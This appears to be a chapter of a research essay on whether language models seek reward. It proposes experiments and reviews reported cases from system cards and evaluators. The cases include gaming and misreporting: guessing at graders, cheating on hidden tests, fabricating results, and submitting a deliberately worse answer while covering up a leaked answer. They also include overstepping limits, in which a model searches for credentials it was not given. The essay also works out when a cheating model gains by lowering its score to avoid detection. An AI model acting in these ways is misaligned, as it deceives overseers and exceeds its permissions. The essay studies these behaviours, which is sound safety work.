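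If the model valued only a full score, all three offers would be equally good to it. Its choices might then depend on the order of the options, so the researchers should shuffle them. They should also make the two larger offers conditional on slightly worse work, such as leaving a known bug in the user's program. An otherwise indifferent model with even a slight preference for good work would reject those offers, while a model that valued a larger number or a longer episode might accept one.

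The number of bugs the model would leave in exchange for reward would also show how much it values a larger number. The researchers could offer rewards of 5, 50 and 500, and record how many bugs it would leave for each increase. If the model valued reward linearly, the second increase would be worth ten times as much to it as the first. If it valued reward logarithmically, the two increases would be worth about the same. If its interest had an upper limit, it would eventually stop leaving more bugs for larger rewards.

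Other pairs of offers could separate the remaining forms of reward.

| First offer | Second offer | What the first choice suggests | What the second choice suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log shows 5 and the update uses 1 | The log shows 1 and the update uses 5 | It wants a high stored number | It wants a high signal to the training software |
| A reviewer approves the work, but the score is 0 | The reviewer rejects the work, but the score is 1 | It wants a good verdict | It wants a good score |
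| A score of 1 and no change to the weights | A score of 0 and an update that strengthens its present behaviour | It wants the score | It wants reinforcement |

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a physical signal, such as a voltage it could raise on a wire, is the reward value being sent to the training software. The researchers would also need a training method that preserves the size of rewards, because under a scale-invariant method such as GRPO, a reward of 5 can have the same effect as a reward of 1.

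Some models might choose a 5 because they have learned that bigger numbers are usually better. As a control, the researchers could make the same offers but describe the numbers as the sizes of unimportant files. The models' choices would count as evidence of reward-seeking only if they preferred bigger numbers more strongly for rewards than for file sizes.

Making the offers genuine would be harder. If the researchers trained the model on its choices, they would teach it which offer to take. If they never delivered the rewards, the offers would be false, and a capable model might suspect this. They could instead apply each reward to a separate copy of the model, discard that copy, and put the next question to the original. The offer would then be genuine for a model that only wanted the episode to receive a high score. But a model that wanted reinforcement might not value changes to a copy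 that would soon be discarded, so its refusal would prove little.

The method of Højmark and colleagues could test beliefs about reward without putting the question in a prompt. One copy of a model could read documents claiming that training uses the number in the log and ignores the number in a register, while another copy reads the reverse. Both would then work on a simulated computer where they could change either number. A model that pursued a high number in the log would change the log in both cases. A model that pursued a high value for whichever number training used would change the log in the first case and the register in the second.

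The researchers should include models that already seem interested in their graders, such as the two that Redwood Research trained, because they would learn nothing about which form of reward a model pursues from one that ignores reward altogether. They should also compare a model trained only on pass-or-fail tests with one trained on visible scores that have no upper limit, such as profits. If only the second model gave something up to get larger numbers, this would support the theory that training on such scores teaches a model to seek more.

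Researchers should also train several copies of each model, changing only the random order of the tasks. If the copies made different choices, that would suggest that training hadn't settled what reward meant to them, and that the answer depended on chance. With 300 choices per condition, researchers could reliably detect differences of about 10 percentage points or more between two copies.

Accepting a larger number takes less effort than working for one, so the last part of the experiment could give a model control of a simulated computer with a full 8-bit reward register, some spare memory, and a user's task that needs the same memory. A model pursuing a full register would leave it at 255 and could finish the task, while a model pursuing the largest possible number would have a reason to take memory from the user. The researchers could vary the amount of spare memory and see whether the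 model stopped expanding the register at 9 bits, at 64 bits, or only when no memory was left.

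## Reward-directed behaviour observed in frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, sometimes reason about graders or cheat on tests in settings that weren't designed to study reward-seeking. Developers report some of these cases in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and outside evaluators report others. Most cases fit several explanations, because nobody set the models' beliefs beforehand or made them choose between forms of reward.

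### Guessing what a grader checks

During training, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about a grader that nobody had mentioned. In one task described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it had to add a promotional post to a company's scheduling tool. It may have suspected a test because the instructions were very detailed and the computer was almost bare. While deciding whether to add a signature, the model listed what the grader would probably check, such as a web link and the absence of hashtags.

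In another task, the user wanted a lesson to go live automatically on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's computer might have its clock wrongly set to an earlier date, and considered how to satisfy that grader instead of asking the user what to do.

Both examples look like attempts to pass a finite list of checks, with no sign that the model was pursuing anything beyond it. Anthropic was concerned that this early version put appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding, but found no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final version. A separate review of 780 test transcripts found one similar case, from a version of the model without its usual safeguards. That version faced two requirements it couldn't fully reconcile, and prioritised the one that a grader could check more easily.

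A model can also represent a grader internally without writing about it. To check for this, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and picked 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) from the model's output in each. A tool called a natural language autoencoder turned the model's internal activity at each token into a short description, and a Claude model judged whether the description concerned a grader. Descriptions concerned a grader in about 5% of episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

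The true rate could be higher, because a sample of 50 random tokens can miss the idea of a grader. If the idea were present at 1% of the tokens in an episode, the sample would include it only about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The rate could also be lower, because the tool sometimes describes things that aren't there. If one mistaken description were enough to flag an episode, errors at one token in a thousand would by themselves flag about 5% of episodes. Anthropic has some confidence from other early experiments that the signal is real, but doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

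The model seemed to adapt its behaviour to game the grader in 0.5% of all sampled episodes. This figure includes episodes in which the prompt mentioned grading, so it isn't a subset of the 5%. Most of the time, the model may only have registered that a grader existed, which doesn't require it to want anything from the grader.

### Suppressing the idea of a grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model released with different safeguards, describes a test of whether the idea of a grader changes a model's behaviour. The test used a somewhat different version of the model and concentrated on coding tasks graded by another model that might be open to manipulation. Signs of grader awareness were more common in these tasks than in ones with less room for manipulation, and became more common during training. A blog summary of the card (Digital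 Applied, 2026) gives second-hand figures, reporting these signs in about 24% of episodes in the riskier tasks, with 6% exploitative.

To find a direction in the model's internal activity that represented grading, the researchers compared its activity on a phrase about an assistant writing code with its activity on longer versions, which added that the assistant would be graded or that it was exploiting its judge. The difference gave them the direction, which they weakened while the model worked. As a control, they did the same with the difference between two sentences about a train.

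When the researchers weakened the model's idea of a grader, the model less often described minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, and it fell most when they weakened the direction most specific to exploiting a judge. These interventions changed how the model presented its work much more than how it solved the problem.

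Of the six forms of reward, the grader's approval fits these habits best, because they make work look careful to a reader but wouldn't help a program pass a fixed set of tests. The fall in reward doesn't show that the model wanted reward, though. Training may have tied the habits to the thought of a grader, as pupils learn to sit up straight when a teacher walks in. Weakening that thought would then remove the habits and the reward they brought.

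Anthropic found little grader awareness when its staff used the model for ordinary work. When it rewrote some training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the three habits became less common and reward fell. However, grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the training tasks must also encourage the habits.

Some of Opus 4.8's honesty might depend on the belief that someone is checking. When Anthropic weakened the model's representations of being tested, the model was somewhat more likely to deceive people without prompting and to leave out important information. The evidence is weak, because the intervention also made the model's output worse in general, and weakening unrelated directions had smaller effects of the same kind.

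Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. This general finding does not show whether the model thinks about graders more or less than its predecessors did.

### Turning down a perfect score

Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An AI that wanted the highest possible score would seem to have no reason to submit a worse answer than it could.

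Anthropic describes a similar episode with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While it was fixing an unrelated problem, an overly broad search displayed the answer. The model submitted the leaked value without saying where it came from. It also widened its reported margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic saw cover-ups like this in only a few cases, and never in the final version.

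These choices are evidence against the idea that the AI simply takes the highest score available. They fit an AI that wants to pass, since a slightly worse answer may be just as likely to pass. They also fit an AI that wants approval, since a suspicious reviewer would withhold it.

An AI that wanted a large number could still hold back for strategic reasons. Suppose a perfect answer scores 1, a slightly worse one scores 0.95, and an AI caught cheating scores 0. Let a be the chance of being caught with the perfect answer, and b the chance with the worse one. The worse answer has the higher expected score if

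0.95 × (1 − b) > 1 − a

If b is 1%, the AI should take less than the perfect score whenever a is more than about 6%. If nobody could check its work, a and b would both be zero and it would take the perfect score. A model's choice of a modest score under supervision is therefore weak evidence of how large a number it would choose without supervision.

An AI that wanted only its current reward would have no reason to hold back unless it expected the check to change that reward, which a check made after the reward was final would not do. An AI that wanted later rewards, or wanted to avoid retraining, would have a reason to hold back whether the check came before or after that point. The quoted reasoning doesn't show when the model expected the check or what it thought would follow.

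A model could also have learned the tactic from human writing about exam cheats who get a few answers wrong on purpose. It would then be imitating them, perhaps without comparing expected scores.

### Cheating on tests

The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that determined whether it passed.

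Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol prevented METR from measuring how capable the model was. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considers none of the figures reliable.

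Learning about hidden tests helps a model pass them, so passing them is the form of reward that best fits this behaviour. A model that wanted a high number in a file would have had more reason to look for the file. METR treats detected cheating as failure, so the model could have been seeking METR's considered approval only if it expected to escape notice. The Decoder reports that it did try to hide what it had done. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by R&D World, acknowledges cases of the model "fabricating research results". The model may have done this to win a reader's approval, but it may just as well have done it to save work.

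A model that tries to please its evaluators can misjudge what they want. In an article on GPT-5.6, the trade publication Forkast reports that a model was completely wrong about what a test was measuring in about 70% of one set of samples, and so chose strategies that didn't help. If the model was pursuing reward in those samples, it was trying to satisfy a grader it had imagined, and its failures would be evidence about its beliefs as much as about what it wanted.

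No model in the cases described here tried to score above the maximum. This is only slight evidence that the models didn't want larger numbers, since the graders may not have allowed scores above the maximum.

### Habits and other motives

Training may have made some of this behaviour a habit. Anthropic took transcripts in which Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved and cut them off just before the act. It then had two versions of the model continue from that point, the final one and an earlier one trained only to predict text. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were among the behaviours that increased most from the earlier version to the final one. In some cases, the researchers searched the training data for telltale phrases and found that training had directly reinforced very similar acts. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens behaviour without becoming the model's goal.

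Opus 4.8 had to work out its theory about the grader's clock for an unusual situation, so a habit of cheating in one particular way can't easily explain it. But training could also have reinforced a more general habit of asking what a grader would check. A model with that habit would look very much like a reward-seeker while it worked on a task. It might have no further interest in reward after a takeover, when no task would prompt the question.

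Models also break rules when there's no sign of a grader. A user once asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a signature, but the model lacked the credentials. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched the computer for credentials it hadn't been given. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its sense of the risk. A model this eager to finish tasks might cheat on a test because it sees passing as the task, regardless of the score the grader records.

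A model that takes harmful actions might also believe that nothing it does is real. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and tried to reproduce the behaviour in a simulated environment. Two other models took harmful actions less often than Claude Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, the result may not carry over to real systems. Claude Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. A reckless model that thinks it is in a simulation could break into a computer without caring about reward.

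A model might also satisfy its grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Such a model would have as much reason to hide stolen answers as one that wanted reward. In the reasoning quoted from the cheating cases, the models discuss graders, checks and suspicion, but not gaining influence or escaping retraining. That slightly favours the simpler motives, but a model hiding a long-term plan might also keep it out of its written reasoning.

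The Claude Fable 5 findings show how much a model's written reasoning can leave out. In one transcript, a coding model found a finished solution in its project's history and used it. Nothing forbade this, but the model didn't mention the source in its report. Its written reasoning presented the choice as good engineering, while the natural language autoencoder described the model as trying to make matching the grader look like good engineering. Anthropic warns against reading these descriptions as the model's literal thoughts. In a different kind of long session, the autoencoder described a model as tired.

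### What models say about themselves

When Mallen tried his satiation offer on Claude Opus 4.6, the model denied being a reward-seeker that "secretly wants a number to go up". The denial appeared in a summary of the model's private reasoning, and Mallen had given it a draft of his essay as background.

The model's denial is weak evidence because it had just read an essay that treats such preferences as unintended, and an AI that wanted approval would have good reason to disown them. In the essay, Redwood Research suggests that an AI might hide a desire for reward out of something like shame, or because it expected developers to trust it with less power if they knew. Even a sincere denial would rule out only one form of reward-seeking, since a model can want to pass a test or please a reviewer without wanting a number to go up.

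An admission wouldn't settle much either. One of the o3 checkpoints from the previous section wrote that it put graders ahead of users, but Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as a striking example. A model's account of its aims can also depend on what it thinks the questioner wants to hear. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 about puzzles in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In one transcript, the model recognised which paper a puzzle came from, recalled the answer the paper defended, and noted that this was the expected answer before giving it.

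Claude Mythos 5 itself doubts such testimony, and in interviews about its circumstances it repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its statements against evidence from inside the model. Internal evidence of a desire for reward would have to come from tools like the natural language autoencoder, which can detect the idea of a grader but can't yet show whether the model wants the grader's approval, a passing result or a higher score.
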